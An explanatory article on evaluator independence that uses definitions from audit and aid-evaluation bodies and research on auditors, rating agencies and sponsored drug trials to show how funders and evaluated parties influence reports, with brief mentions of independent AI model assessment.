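# Evaluator independence when funders or evaluated parties control critical reports

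## What evaluator independence means

Evaluator independence means that a person or organisation examining something on other people's behalf is free to reach its own findings and make them known. The issue arises when people must rely on a judgement they cannot easily check, such as whether an aid programme worked, a company's accounts are honest, or an AI model is safe to release. An evaluator is independent to the extent that no one with a stake in the result can change the report's content or decide whether and when it is published.

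Several bodies have written standards for independence, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Government auditors did so early, and their international organisation, INTOSAI, has had a statement of principles, the Lima Declaration, since 1977. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose development committee sets standards for aid, followed with principles for evaluating aid in 1991, and the evaluation offices of the United Nations agreed their own norms in 2005. Accountants in private practice have a separate code with its own independence standards, set by IESBA, the profession's international ethics board. Its latest edition came out in October 2025, according to IESBA's *Overview of Code 2025 Volume 1* (2025).

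### The people involved

If a charity drills village wells and a research firm visits them two years later to count how many still give water, the charity is the evaluated party and the firm is the evaluator. The commissioner orders the count and sets its terms, including the questions and the deadline. The funder supplies the firm's money, by fee or by grant. One body often fills several of these roles, as when the charity commissions and pays for the study itself. The roles can also be separate, as when a ministry commissions the study with a foundation's money.

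Independence matters mostly for the sake of readers who rely on the report, such as a second foundation deciding whether to give the charity money. Such a reader usually has no contract with anyone involved, did not see the drafts and will never visit the wells.

The charity hopes for a high count, while a minister who wants to cut the water budget may hope for a low one. Either would have a conflict of interest as an evaluator, meaning a tie that gives them a reason to prefer one result over another. Either could also distort someone else's evaluation if they had leverage over the evaluator. Leverage is the power to give or withhold something the evaluator needs, whether or not anyone uses it.

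### In fact and in appearance

Auditors distinguish independence of mind from independence in appearance. Picciotto, in *The Logic of Evaluation Independence and Its Relevance to International Financial Institutions*, quotes the definitions from the 2010 handbook of the International Federation of Accountants. Independence of mind means that no outside influence compromises the professional's judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a "reasonable and informed third party", knowing all the relevant facts and the safeguards in place, would conclude that the professional's judgement had been compromised. The code of ICAEW (2026), the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, still requires members to apply a "reasonable and informed third party test" when they look for threats to their ethical principles.

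Independence of mind, more often called independence in fact, can exist without the appearance of independence. An auditor may get most of her income from one client and still write exactly what she thinks. She may also appear independent because she has no visible tie to a client, even though she has quietly agreed to go easy on it. Appearance matters because readers cannot inspect the auditor's mind. Most of their evidence is who paid, who held the data and who had to approve the text, if somebody discloses those facts.

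Both kinds of independence differ from impartiality, which concerns how the evaluator treats the material. According to an ethics text for evaluations published by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, evaluators must keep their independence of judgement when someone presses them to adopt a position, while impartiality means giving a balanced account of strengths and weaknesses that draws on a wide range of people. An evaluator free of all pressure can still be prejudiced, or partial on purpose. In an online discussion among practitioners that began with Bounfour's *Neutrality-impartiality-independence. At which stage of the evaluation is each concept important?*, the consultant Silva Ferretti wrote that many of her evaluations are deliberately not neutral, because she seeks out women, outcasts and others whom programmes seldom hear. That is a reasonable objection to neutrality as a universal goal,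 but not to independence, which she would lose if the charity could stop her from talking to those people.

Competence is also a separate quality. Bounfour, replying to a worry about evaluators who do not know the local conditions, pointed out that the ability to analyse the data is a matter of skill and has no bearing on independence or impartiality. None of these qualities guarantees accuracy. A friendly firm paid by the charity may correctly report that eight wells in ten work. A university team with its own money might count in the dry season, find half the wells empty and wrongly conclude that they had failed, when they would refill with the next rains. But readers have less reason to believe a dependent evaluator's number, even when it is correct.

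### Content, timing and release

An interested party can defeat the purpose of an evaluation without influencing the evaluator's judgement, by controlling the report's content, timing or release. It can reword findings or cut a chapter. It can delay the report so that, for example, a count of broken wells arrives a month after the foundation has renewed the grant. It can also withhold the whole report.

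Government auditors have the clearest rule on this. INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2007) sets out eight principles for supreme audit institutions (SAIs), the national offices that audit governments. Principle 5 gives them a right and a duty to report, and says the law should require them to do so at least once a year. Principle 6 leaves the content, timing and publication of reports to the auditor. Picciotto reaches a similar list by asking what sort of organisation makes evaluation pointless. His examples include organisations that withhold information, so that no product can be critical, and those that delay the work or its disclosure until after the decision it might have informed. He adds a subtler method, which is to steer evaluators towards questions that do not matter. The interested party can then shape the report's content through the terms of reference, even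 if the evaluator writes every sentence.

The accountants' two definitions do not fully cover a client's control over the report. An evaluator may be independent in fact, with her judgment free throughout, yet readers never see her report because the client suppresses it. A definition that serves readers therefore has to cover what happens to the report as well as the evaluator's state of mind.

### How the professional definitions differ

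The OECD has defined "independent evaluation" twice. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results Based Management* (2002) defines it as an evaluation by people "free of the control of those responsible" for designing and carrying out the programme. A note adds freedom from political influence and organisational pressure, full access to information, and full autonomy in investigating and reporting. The current text, in OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), moves the contents of that note into the definition and drops the phrase about control. The people who designed and ran the programme now appear only in a new note, as a source of potential bias. That note also states that funding arrangements and reporting lines can support independence.

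The older definition named a specific source of pressure, so one could check it against an organisation chart, but it didn't cover pressure from anyone else. The newer definition covers pressure from any source. However, it qualifies political influence with the word "undue" and doesn't specify who decides how much influence is due.

*Norms and Standards for Evaluation* (2016), from UNEG, the network of UN evaluation offices, gives a longer definition with two parts. Behavioural independence is the ability to evaluate "without undue influence by any party", and it includes protection for evaluators' careers. Organisational independence means that the evaluation office is separate from management, has adequate resources, controls its own agenda and reports directly to the governing body or the executive head. The UN norms also give the head of evaluation the power to publish, whereas both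 OECD definitions refer to reporting findings but not to publishing them. A separate norm on impartiality bars people from evaluating a programme if they have ever been directly responsible for its policy, design or management, or expect to be in the near future.

The auditors' approach differs from these in starting with how the arrangement looks to an outsider. The OECD and UN definitions describe conditions around the evaluator, such as access, resources and reporting lines, and do not include a separate test of how the arrangement would look to an informed stranger. The accountants' two-part definition has that test but does not mention access to information, which the OECD treats as part of independence. A 2016 UN Development Programme report, cited in the summary of the practitioners' discussion by EvalForward, a forum for evaluators, takes a middle course. It separates formal independence,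 the structural freedom from control, from substantial independence, an objective assessment free of undue influence. Readers can verify formal independence from documents but mostly have to infer substantial independence.

None of these bodies treats being outside the organisation as enough to make an evaluator independent. The 2002 glossary already had a separate entry for "external evaluation", meaning evaluation by people outside both the donor and the implementing organisation. Picciotto argues that outsiders hired by the programme's managers may be less free than an internal office that answers to the governing board, because the outsiders depend on those managers for their fees.

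### Four cases

*The evaluated party pays but cannot change the text.* The charity hires the firm for a fixed fee, and the contract leaves the wording, the date and the publication to the firm. The firm loses independence in appearance, because any informed outsider can see that it may want another contract. It may well keep its independence in fact, although payment can bias judgement without anyone intending it. If the contract instead gives the charity ownership of the finished report, the charity controls its release, and the firm's freedom over the wording is of little use to the reader.

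*The evaluated party pays nothing but can withdraw access.* Suppose the firm now lives on its own endowment and may publish what it likes, but the charity holds the only list of where the wells are and can end the site visits at any time. An AI company that lends outsiders an unreleased model is in much the same position. A reader who checks only for money will find nothing wrong, but the firm has a reason to soften its findings if it hopes to return next year. If it does soften them, it loses independence in fact, though the outward signs of independence remain. Even if it doesn't, it will see only the wells on the list it receives. The evaluation fails under the OECD's definitions because access that the charity can withdraw is not full access. It also fails the accountants' test of appearance if the imagined third party knows the terms of access, though real readers often don't.

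*A donor pays for an evaluation of a programme it finances itself.* Suppose a foundation pays a charity to build wells, then pays a firm to count them. The charity has no hold over the firm, and by the 2002 glossary the evaluation is independent so long as the foundation took no part in designing or running the programme. But a low count would reflect badly on the people who chose to make the grant, so the evaluation loses independence in appearance. Whether it also loses independence in fact depends on who inside the foundation commissions it. An officer who championed the grant has reason to want a good result, and participants in the EvalForward discussion singled out commissioners who also ran the programme as a source of pressure. A separate office that had no part in the grant decision raises less concern. The foundation also has a reason to want accurate findings, because it is spending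 its own money, and a donor that wants to spend the next grant well needs to know if the pumps are broken. For Picciotto, the question is whether the commissioner has no stake in the programme and truly wants to find out if it works.

*A donor with no role in the work has a stake in the evaluated party.* A non-profit laboratory is testing hand pumps, and one donor to its general budget owns shares in a company whose pump is being tested. The donor did not ask for the test, will not see a draft and may not know that the test is under way. The laboratory loses only independence in appearance, at least until its staff learn of the shareholding and begin to think about next year's grant. A gift that covers most of the laboratory's budget would trouble an informed outsider far more than a small one. Conflict-of-interest rules that cover only the evaluator's own people can miss this case. ECG's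 *Template for Assessing the Independence of Evaluation Organizations*, which the evaluation heads of the international development banks use, includes a check for rules that stop staff from evaluating entities in which they hold a financial interest, but such rules would not cover a donor's shares.

In all four cases the interested party may behave well. A definition based on what a party *can* do will therefore class a good deal of honest work as less than independent, and evaluators sometimes resent that. The definition is still practical, because outsiders can often learn that a power exists but very seldom whether anyone used it.

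### Why evaluators cannot stand fully apart

Evaluators depend on others for money, data and interviews, so they cannot be completely independent. INTOSAI acknowledges this limit for its own members in *Independence*, which reproduces an article of the Lima Declaration. The article rules out complete independence for any body that is part of the state, and claims for auditors only the functional and organisational independence their work requires.

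Money is the most obvious tie between an evaluator and the body it evaluates. A national auditor's funds normally come from the state it examines. The IMF's *Independent Supreme Audit Institutions Promoting Fiscal Transparency* (2023) notes that an auditor may have a mandate as broad as the Mexico Declaration recommends and still lack the funds to carry it out. *Making SAI independence a reality*, from PASAI, the association of Pacific audit offices, reports that many audit institutions in the Commonwealth fall well short of the Mexico standard.

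Information and cooperation are harder to replace than money. An evaluator may find another funder, but only the charity has the drilling records, and the staff who know why a pump failed have to be willing to talk. Picciotto warns that a "name and shame" approach cuts evaluators off from what people know but have not written down. He quotes the New Zealand evaluator Jane Davidson, who asks why anyone would share insights with a stranger they have no reason to trust. Some evaluators in the EvalForward discussion also feared that a colleague who keeps well away from a programme will analyse it superficially.

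Some influence will always pass between the parties, and much of it does good. Lyn Pleger, Fritz Sager and three colleagues compared surveys of evaluators in four countries for an article in the *American Journal of Evaluation*. In *Prone to Pressure* (2016), a summary of that article for Social Science Space, Pleger and Sager report that the person who hires the evaluator is the one who most often tries to exert influence. They reject preventing influence under all circumstances, because contract research inherently involves an exchange, and they ask for a way to tell constructive cooperation from misrepresentation. In the wells example, the charity could use its comments on the same draft to say that the firm's staff visited the wrong village or to ask the firm to describe six broken pumps as "awaiting maintenance". An accuracy review allows the charity to send either comment and lets the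 firm decide what to change, whereas an approval right prevents the firm from publishing until the charity is satisfied.

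## How funding gives leverage over an evaluator

A party with no right to approve a report may still influence it, because an evaluator that hopes for another contract may write with that hope in mind. The reasoning behind this worry has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The evaluator needs something that an interested party can give or withhold.
2. That party prefers a favourable report.
3. It can tell which evaluators are likely to be favourable, and it can act on that knowledge.
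4. Reputation, law and conscience do not fully offset the resulting pressure.
5. Therefore reports lean favourable on average, even if nobody asks for a change.

The conclusion is about averages, so it doesn't show that any particular report is too lenient. It also doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Some honest evaluators are more generous than others, and if clients keep rehiring the generous ones, the reports that readers see will tend to be favourable.

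### What evaluators need and what payers want

The first premise is weakest for large evaluators, which can afford to lose a client. In the 1980s the accounting researchers DeAngelo and Simunic argued that large audit firms should therefore resist pressure better than small ones. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, describe the research on this point as inconclusive, and add that even if the firm can afford to lose the client, the partner in charge often can't, because her career depends on her success with individual accounts. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that many organisations that assess AI are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies whose models they test.

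The objection to the second premise is that some clients want a strict evaluator. Investors have little reason to trust the accounts of a company whose auditor will approve anything, so a sound company may gain by hiring a rigorous one. An essay in Erinc's doctoral thesis, written with Angela Pettinicchio, offers some support. They found that companies tended to prefer audit firms that had done better in inspections by the PCAOB, the US body that oversees auditors of listed companies. But a company can want an auditor with a good public record and still hope it will be lenient with the company's own accounts. And the companies with the most to hide, the ones readers need to hear about, have the least reason to pay for a rigorous auditor.

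The people who use an evaluator's reports may also want good news. A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and some agencies charge the investors who use the grades instead of the borrowers who receive them. In the draft paper *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) studied one such agency, Egan-Jones, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds that offered a higher yield. Fazeli's explanation is that regulators make some investors hold more capital against badly rated bonds, so a generous rating lets those investors buy a high-yielding bond without the extra capital. Changing who pays an evaluator may therefore only change whose preferences it has reason to satisfy.

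### How a payer can act on its preference

A dissatisfied client can hire a different evaluator next time. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical audit report. How much this threat matters depends on what the evaluator would lose. *The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) describes a model that DeAngelo published in 1981. In this model, a new auditor has to learn the client's business and switching also costs the client money, so the existing auditor can charge more than the work costs it. Economists call this surplus a quasi-rent. To win it, auditors price the first audit below cost, a practice known as low-balling. They recover the money only if the client keeps them on, so after the first year the client can pressure them by threatening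 to leave. Moore and colleagues cite some evidence that low-balling makes auditors more willing to give in to clients, but note that other researchers dispute it.

A client can also pick a lenient evaluator if it has a choice, but large US bond issuers have had little choice. *Is there a relationship benefit in credit ratings* (2011) describes a "two-rating norm", under which an issuer that wants to reach a broad pool of investors needs ratings from both Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). It cites a study in which virtually all large US bonds issued from 2002 to 2006 had both. An issuer that must use both agencies can't reward the more lenient one by dropping the other. This is a good objection to the third premise, but only where such a norm exists. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* estimates how generous each agency tends to be towards each company, and finds that new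 bonds are more likely to carry a rating from an agency that tends to rate the company generously. The pattern is strongest among bonds with a single rating. Issuers also often delayed the less favourable rating until they had sold the bond.

Evaluators that sell other services have more to lose than the evaluation fee. According to Moore and colleagues, consulting and other non-audit work brought the major accounting firms 66% of their revenues and 70% of their profits by 1999. Investment banks had a similar problem because their analysts rated the shares of companies whose business the banks wanted. In 2000, while US share prices were falling, 99% of brokerage analysts' recommendations remained "strong buy", "buy" or "hold". Over-optimism could explain part of that figure, but probably not all of it.

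A foundation that stops funding an evaluator may not need a replacement, whereas a client that drops its auditor has to find another one. The foundation can also usually decline to renew a grant without giving a reason. An evaluator whose grant ends after a critical report may never learn whether the report was the cause. Other grantees can't tell either, and they may become more cautious even if the foundation had only changed its priorities. Some fields have few funders, so losing one can be serious. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support for AI assessors unpredictable and insufficient.

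Leverage can also come through ownership. From 2001 to 2010, the two largest shareholders of Moody's, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5% of it. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to the bonds of companies in which these shareholders had important investments, and that the gap widened with the size and length of the investment. Prospective jobs can have a similar effect, because an auditor who hopes to work for a client has a reason to please it that does not appear in the audit firm's accounts.

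### Why conscience is a weak check

Most evaluators would say they would never trade a finding for a fee, and most probably mean it. Moore and colleagues think this sincerity is why the problem persists. In their theory of "moral seduction," pressure to slant conclusions builds gradually and most professionals don't notice it. People with a stake in a conclusion pay more attention to the evidence for it and look harder for faults in the evidence against it, even when they are trying to be fair. Research they cite has found the same weakness in professional auditors as in lay people.

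*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) used a set of studies to test whether people affiliated with an interested party believe what they report, by comparing their public statements with their private judgements. The affiliation shifted both, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective, which suggests that they were not merely shading their public statements.

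Two habits make the bias worse in auditing. People are more willing to approve a slanted proposal that someone else has made than to make one themselves, and an auditor's job is to approve or reject the client's figures. People also tend to stick with their earlier decisions. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who lets a borderline accounting practice pass in the first year. In the second year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was doubtful. In the third year the auditor signs accounts that clearly break the rules, hoping that the client will fix them before the next audit. By the fourth year the auditor and the client are hiding the problem together. Moore and colleagues offer this sequence as a hypothesis about how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came to approve the books of Enron, the energy company whose collapse also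 brought down Andersen.

If bias is mostly unconscious, looking for proof of corruption will miss it. When the US securities regulator held hearings on auditors' consulting work in 2000, its commissioners looked for an email or memo that would show deliberate wrongdoing, and industry lobbyists replied that nobody had shown a single audit to be tainted. Moore and colleagues compare this to asking for proof that smoking caused one particular patient's lung cancer. The comparison is fair, but it also means that no single case can refute their theory, so the theory has to rest on experiments and statistics. Another researcher, Nelson, disagreed with them, partly about who should bear the burden of proof. He argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming the system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing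 are highly exaggerated*, answered that doing nothing was riskier.

### An invented example

Some softening may still be deliberate, because it can pay. Suppose a research firm has a contract worth 200,000 a year and hopes to keep it for five more years, for a total of 1 million. If a favourable report gives the firm a 90% chance of keeping the contract and a critical report gives it a 60% chance, being critical lowers its expected revenue by 30% of 1 million, or 300,000.

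Softening the report is risky too. If someone exposes it, the firm will lose 2 million in other business and legal costs. At a 10% chance of exposure the expected cost is 200,000, so softening pays. At 20% the expected cost is 400,000 and softening doesn't pay. The two sides balance at 15%. (For simplicity, the firm keeps either all five years or none, and a payment in year five counts as much as one in year one.)

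The answer changes with the assumptions. In this table the chance of exposure is 10% except in the second row.

| Case | Expected gain from softening | Expected cost of exposure | Does softening pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 300,000 | 200,000 | Yes |
| Chance of exposure is 20% | 300,000 | 400,000 | No |
| Only a quarter of the fee is profit | 75,000 | 200,000 | No |
| A larger firm would lose 10 million | 300,000 | 1,000,000 | No |
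| Partner in the larger firm, with a bonus of 20,000 a year from the contract and 200,000 to lose | 30,000 | 20,000 | Yes |

The third row uses profit instead of the fee because a firm that loses a contract also saves the cost of the work. DeAngelo's model uses the surplus for the same reason. In the last two rows, the firm and its partner have opposite incentives over the same report. The firm then has good reason to check its partners' work, but the partner writes the report.

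The gap between 90% and 60% reflects the third premise. If the client couldn't tell a critical evaluator from a lenient one, or couldn't act on the difference, both figures would be 90% and softening would gain the firm nothing. The calculation also assumes that the firm knows it is softening. A larger penalty would do much less to deter an evaluator who sincerely believes that the six broken pumps are "awaiting maintenance".

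### The case for reputation

The best argument against the fourth premise is that evaluators sell credibility. A rating or an audit opinion is worth paying for only if outsiders believe it, so an agency that flatters one client reduces the value of what it sells to all the others. Larger evaluators have more to lose, and no single client can pay enough to make up for the loss. On this view, dependence on fees keeps an evaluator honest, because it would lose the fees if it lost its reputation. Andersen's collapse shows that an evaluator can lose its whole business this way.

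Covitz and Harrison (2004) tested this defence in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*. An agency protecting its clients would delay downgrading them, and investors would have marked down their bonds well before the downgrade. They compared about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P with bond prices to see how far the market had anticipated the downgrades, and concluded that the agencies' concern for their reputations outweighed their conflicts of interest. Investors can also protect themselves to some extent. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* found that bonds with inflated ratings were more likely to default, but that buyers had demanded higher yields on them.

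Reputation can restrain an evaluator only if people eventually find out that it was wrong. Moore and colleagues doubt that distant and uncertain penalties can outweigh the immediate rewards of pleasing a client, and they note that a 1995 US law weakened the legal threat by making accounting firms liable only for their own share of the losses in securities fraud cases. Andersen had a lot to lose and had an internal group that was meant to hold its auditors to high standards, but senior people in the firm overruled that group's recommendations on Enron. The firm's reputation had also survived an earlier scandal at another client, Waste Management, which had overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years.

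A good reputation is also worth less if it no longer brings high profits. Becker and Milbourn (2009) found that the two dominant rating agencies gave higher ratings after a third became a serious competitor. Their ratings also became less closely related to bond yields, which suggests that the ratings carried less information. Becker and Milbourn infer that competition had weakened the agencies' incentive to protect their reputations.

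The defence is therefore strongest for evaluators with many clients, good profits and judgements that events will soon test. Anyone can see whether a bond defaults and which agency rated it. The firm that counts wells faces much less risk, because probably nobody will recount them.

### Bond ratings when the issuer began to pay

A change in who paid rating agencies gave researchers something close to an experiment. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while S&P charged investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

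Using the same bonds rules out the most obvious alternative explanations. If the economy had improved or companies had become safer, Moody's ratings should have risen too. According to Jiang and colleagues' 2011 summary of the study, S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, which lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. That saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 money, which implies a typical bond of about $51 million. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest.

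*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* shows that ratings rose, but higher ratings are not necessarily worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switches and reaches a conclusion more favorable to issuer-pay. A company that has a contract with an agency may give it information that investors never see, so S&P's ratings may have risen because it had learned good news. In this study, the more optimistic ratings by issuer-paid agencies predict higher future profits, and those agencies became more accurate and timely predictors of default than the investor-paid ones.

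Both explanations may be partly right, since payment can give an agency both information and a reason to be generous. The increase was concentrated in high-fee and riskier bonds, which looks like favouritism, but private information may also matter most for risky companies, so this pattern is inconclusive. Default records strongly support the information explanation, because an agency that was only flattering its clients should have become worse at predicting which of them would default.

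Later evidence is less favourable to the agencies. A study summarised by the journal Review of Finance compared rating errors across types of debt and found that the agencies gave the most generous ratings to whichever type earned them the most. In 2005 they earned two and a half times as much from structured finance, which packages loans such as mortgages into securities, as from corporate bonds. By 2009 they earned more from corporate bonds. Better information about issuers would not obviously explain why the most generous ratings went to the type of debt that earned the most.

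### Audit and non-audit fees

Auditors have been studied far more than rating agencies, but the findings are much less conclusive. Most studies test whether auditors who earn more from a client, especially from consulting, are more lenient with it. An influential 2002 paper by Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found that they were. Companies that paid a larger share of their auditor's fees for non-audit work made more unusual accounting adjustments that raised their profits, and were more likely to meet or beat analysts' forecasts. According to *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality*, a statistical synthesis of this literature, the drafters of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act relied on that paper in restricting non-audit services after the Enron scandal. At least three later papers challenged the result.

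Several studies test more directly whether fees make auditors lenient. Auditors are supposed to issue a warning, called a going-concern opinion, when they doubt that a company can stay in business. This can make it very hard for the company to raise money, so a lenient auditor would be expected to issue fewer. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between these opinions and non-audit fees, audit fees or the two combined. *Auditor Fees and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions on Bankrupt Companies* also found no significant relationship between fees and warnings among 203 companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2013, all of which might have been expected to receive a warning.

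One earlier study suggested that, after Sarbanes-Oxley, auditors became stricter with the clients they depended on most. Kao, Li and Zhang, in *Did SOX influence the association between fee dependence and auditors' propensity*, extended the data to 2011 and found little association between fee dependence and strictness in the years after 2003. They concluded that the strictness had probably been a temporary reaction to public scrutiny. In Australia, however, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors with larger non-audit fees gave fewer going-concern opinions to distressed clients. These auditors may have been lenient, or their other work may have helped them see which clients would recover.

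Quick and colleagues reviewed 124 publications on non-audit fees. Of the 19 studies of going-concern opinions in their tables, ten found no significant effect, four linked higher fees to lower audit quality, and five had mixed results. No significant effect was also the most common finding across all their measures, although most British studies found a harmful effect. Tax advice was sometimes associated with better audits, perhaps because the auditor learned something useful. The studies also mostly found that investors trust audits less when non-audit fees are high, so consulting clearly harms what auditors call independence in appearance. Its effect on independence in fact remains uncertain.

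*Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality* found a harmful effect after pooling the results, but the correlation was only 0.02, so fees would account for just 0.04% (0.02 squared) of the differences in reporting quality. A small average effect can hide larger effects in some offices. According to the Mendoza School of Business, Beardsley and his co-authors found that audit quality fell once non-audit fees made up about a quarter of an office's fees from audit clients.

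A laboratory study offers one possible explanation for why consulting appears to have a weak average effect on audit quality. In *The Impact of Consulting Services on Audit Quality*, Kowaleski, Mayhew and Tegeler (2018) set up experimental markets in which some auditors sold consulting and others didn't. Their planned analysis found no difference in audit quality, though quality varied more when auditors sold consulting. An unplanned analysis suggested that these auditors cooperated more with managers, which made audits better when the manager wanted a good audit and worse when the manager wanted a poor one. This second finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If it holds, consulting gives clients more influence over the audit, and its average effect on quality depends on what those clients want.

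The published record may also misrepresent the size of the effect. Quick and colleagues suspect that it overstates the harm, because journals usually prefer significant results. But the accounting scholar Francis thought this field was unusual, because the profession disliked the 2002 findings and leading journals then published replications they would normally have rejected. The measures are also poor, because researchers can't observe audit quality and instead count adjustments and warnings, which have many causes besides a lenient auditor.

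Even so, the null results are evidence against a large effect from consulting fees, and some popular accounts overstate the effect. Koivula and Tlaie write that research on auditing shows that such incentives systematically bias findings towards management, and they cite Enron as an example of the effect of consulting fees. Andersen earned roughly as much from auditing Enron as from its other work there. DeFond and Francis reviewed the research in 2005 and found no evidence that the non-audit fees caused the trouble.

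The results are much less informative about fees in general, because nearly all these studies compare auditors who earn more from a client with auditors who earn less, and the client hired and paid all of them. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, points out that companies hire, pay and can fire their own auditors. If that arrangement makes all audits somewhat lenient, comparing these auditors with each other won't reveal it. Researchers have to vary who pays, as they can with drug trials that have different sponsors and as one team did in an experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

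## Pressure on what a report says

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviews research that compares drug trials funded by manufacturers with drug trials funded by others. Lundh and four co-authors wrote it for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. It draws on 75 papers, which together compare more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Trials with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to favour the product in their overall conclusions. If 50 in every 100 other trials found that a drug worked, about 64 in every 100 industry trials would.

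Lundh and colleagues found that industry trials were no different from other trials in how they assigned patients to treatments, kept track of them or selected outcomes to report, and were better at concealing who was getting which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the standard checklists miss whatever causes the bias. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the ways they suspect sponsors bias results: how they frame the question, how they design and conduct the trial, how they analyse the data, which results they report, and "spin" in the conclusions. Most of these come before anyone drafts a report, so a sponsor could get a favourable paper without asking for any edits.

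A more innocent explanation is that companies pay mainly for trials of drugs they already expect to work. That could account for the better results, but it doesn't obviously account for the review's finding that conclusions agreed with results less often in industry trials than in other trials (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called the evidence "definitive" in the Medical Xpress article, but the review itself rates the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The review had only four papers on side effects, too few to show a difference either way.

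Newer figures are consistent with this. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Trials with favourable results may be cited more often, which would raise both figures.

### Surveys of evaluators and clients

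Several teams have asked the people involved about dealings between sponsors and researchers, which trial statistics can't show. Morris and Clark (2013), in *You Want Me to Do WHAT?*, wrote to a random sample of more than 2,500 members of the American Evaluation Association and asked about pressure from important stakeholders to misrepresent findings. A conference paper of the same title (Morris, 2009) reports 940 replies. In Britain, *Evaluation under contract*, by the LSE GV314 Group of staff and students on a course at the London School of Economics, surveyed academics who had recently evaluated policies for the government.

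In the Netherlands, a television programme reported in December 2017 that senior justice ministry officials had interfered with a study of the ministry's soft drugs policy by its own research unit, the WODC. The minister ordered an inquiry. *Policy research under pressure* describes the inquiry's survey of the unit's researchers, outside researchers, ministry officials and members of the committees that supervise each study. Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn (2023), in *Don't you forget about me*, put similar questions to American clients, the people who commission evaluations.

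| Who answered | Replies | Response rate | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American evaluators | about 940 | 37% | 42% had met pressure to misrepresent findings |
| Academics working for British government | 204 | 57% | 52% had received a request for substantial changes to their latest draft |
| Dutch researchers, officials and committee members | 673 | 23% to 53%, depending on the group | 23% to 29% of researchers and committee members had met unwanted influence in the past two years |
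| American clients | 62 | about 0.1% | 84% of the 26 who answered had used "destructive" influence at least once |

(*Policy research under pressure* gives the response rate for committee members as 31%, but 360 replies from 1,555 people is 23%.)

These results can't be ranked against each other, because the American evaluators could count any episode in their careers, the Dutch survey asked about two years, and the British question about drafts covered one report and did not ask whether the changes were improper. *Policy research under pressure* also overstates what one figure from the British survey shows when it says that only 17% of the academics had experienced no pressure. The LSE group did find that about one in six reported none of its three signs of pressure, but one of those signs was that the government had helped to develop the research questions, which many clients do for good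 reasons.

The low response rates add more uncertainty, because evaluators who have had a bad experience may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. The true figure for the American sample would be about 16% instead of 42% if none of the people who didn't respond had ever faced pressure, and 79% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't narrow the range.

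*Are Some Countries More Prone to Pressure Evaluators Than Others?* (Pleger, Sager and colleagues, 2017) compared the American and British surveys with one from Germany and one from Switzerland, and identified commissioners as the main source of influence. Pressure on evaluators seemed more common in Germany, though German evaluators were no more likely to give way to it. The article suggests that Germany's strong state tradition may explain the pressure, but this is speculative because the surveys asked different questions of different kinds of people. According to Social Science Space, 70% of the American respondents who had experienced pressure had experienced it in more than one evaluation.

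### The question and the comparison

The LSE group's clearest result was that reports supported the policy less often when the researchers chose the questions. The government had precise questions from the start in 45% of cases, developed them with the researchers in 26% and left them to the researchers in 27%. Of the 43 reports where the researchers chose, 23% supported the policy, compared with 50% of the 80 where the government chose and 57% of the 44 where they chose together. No later form of pressure had a comparable link with favourable reports. Page, the professor who ran the project, concluded that governments influence research most effectively by specifying it at the outset.

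One academic told the group that detailed specifications gave officials many chances to avoid difficult results. In the wells example, the charity could ask the firm to find out whether villagers were pleased to get a well, but not whether the well still gave water.

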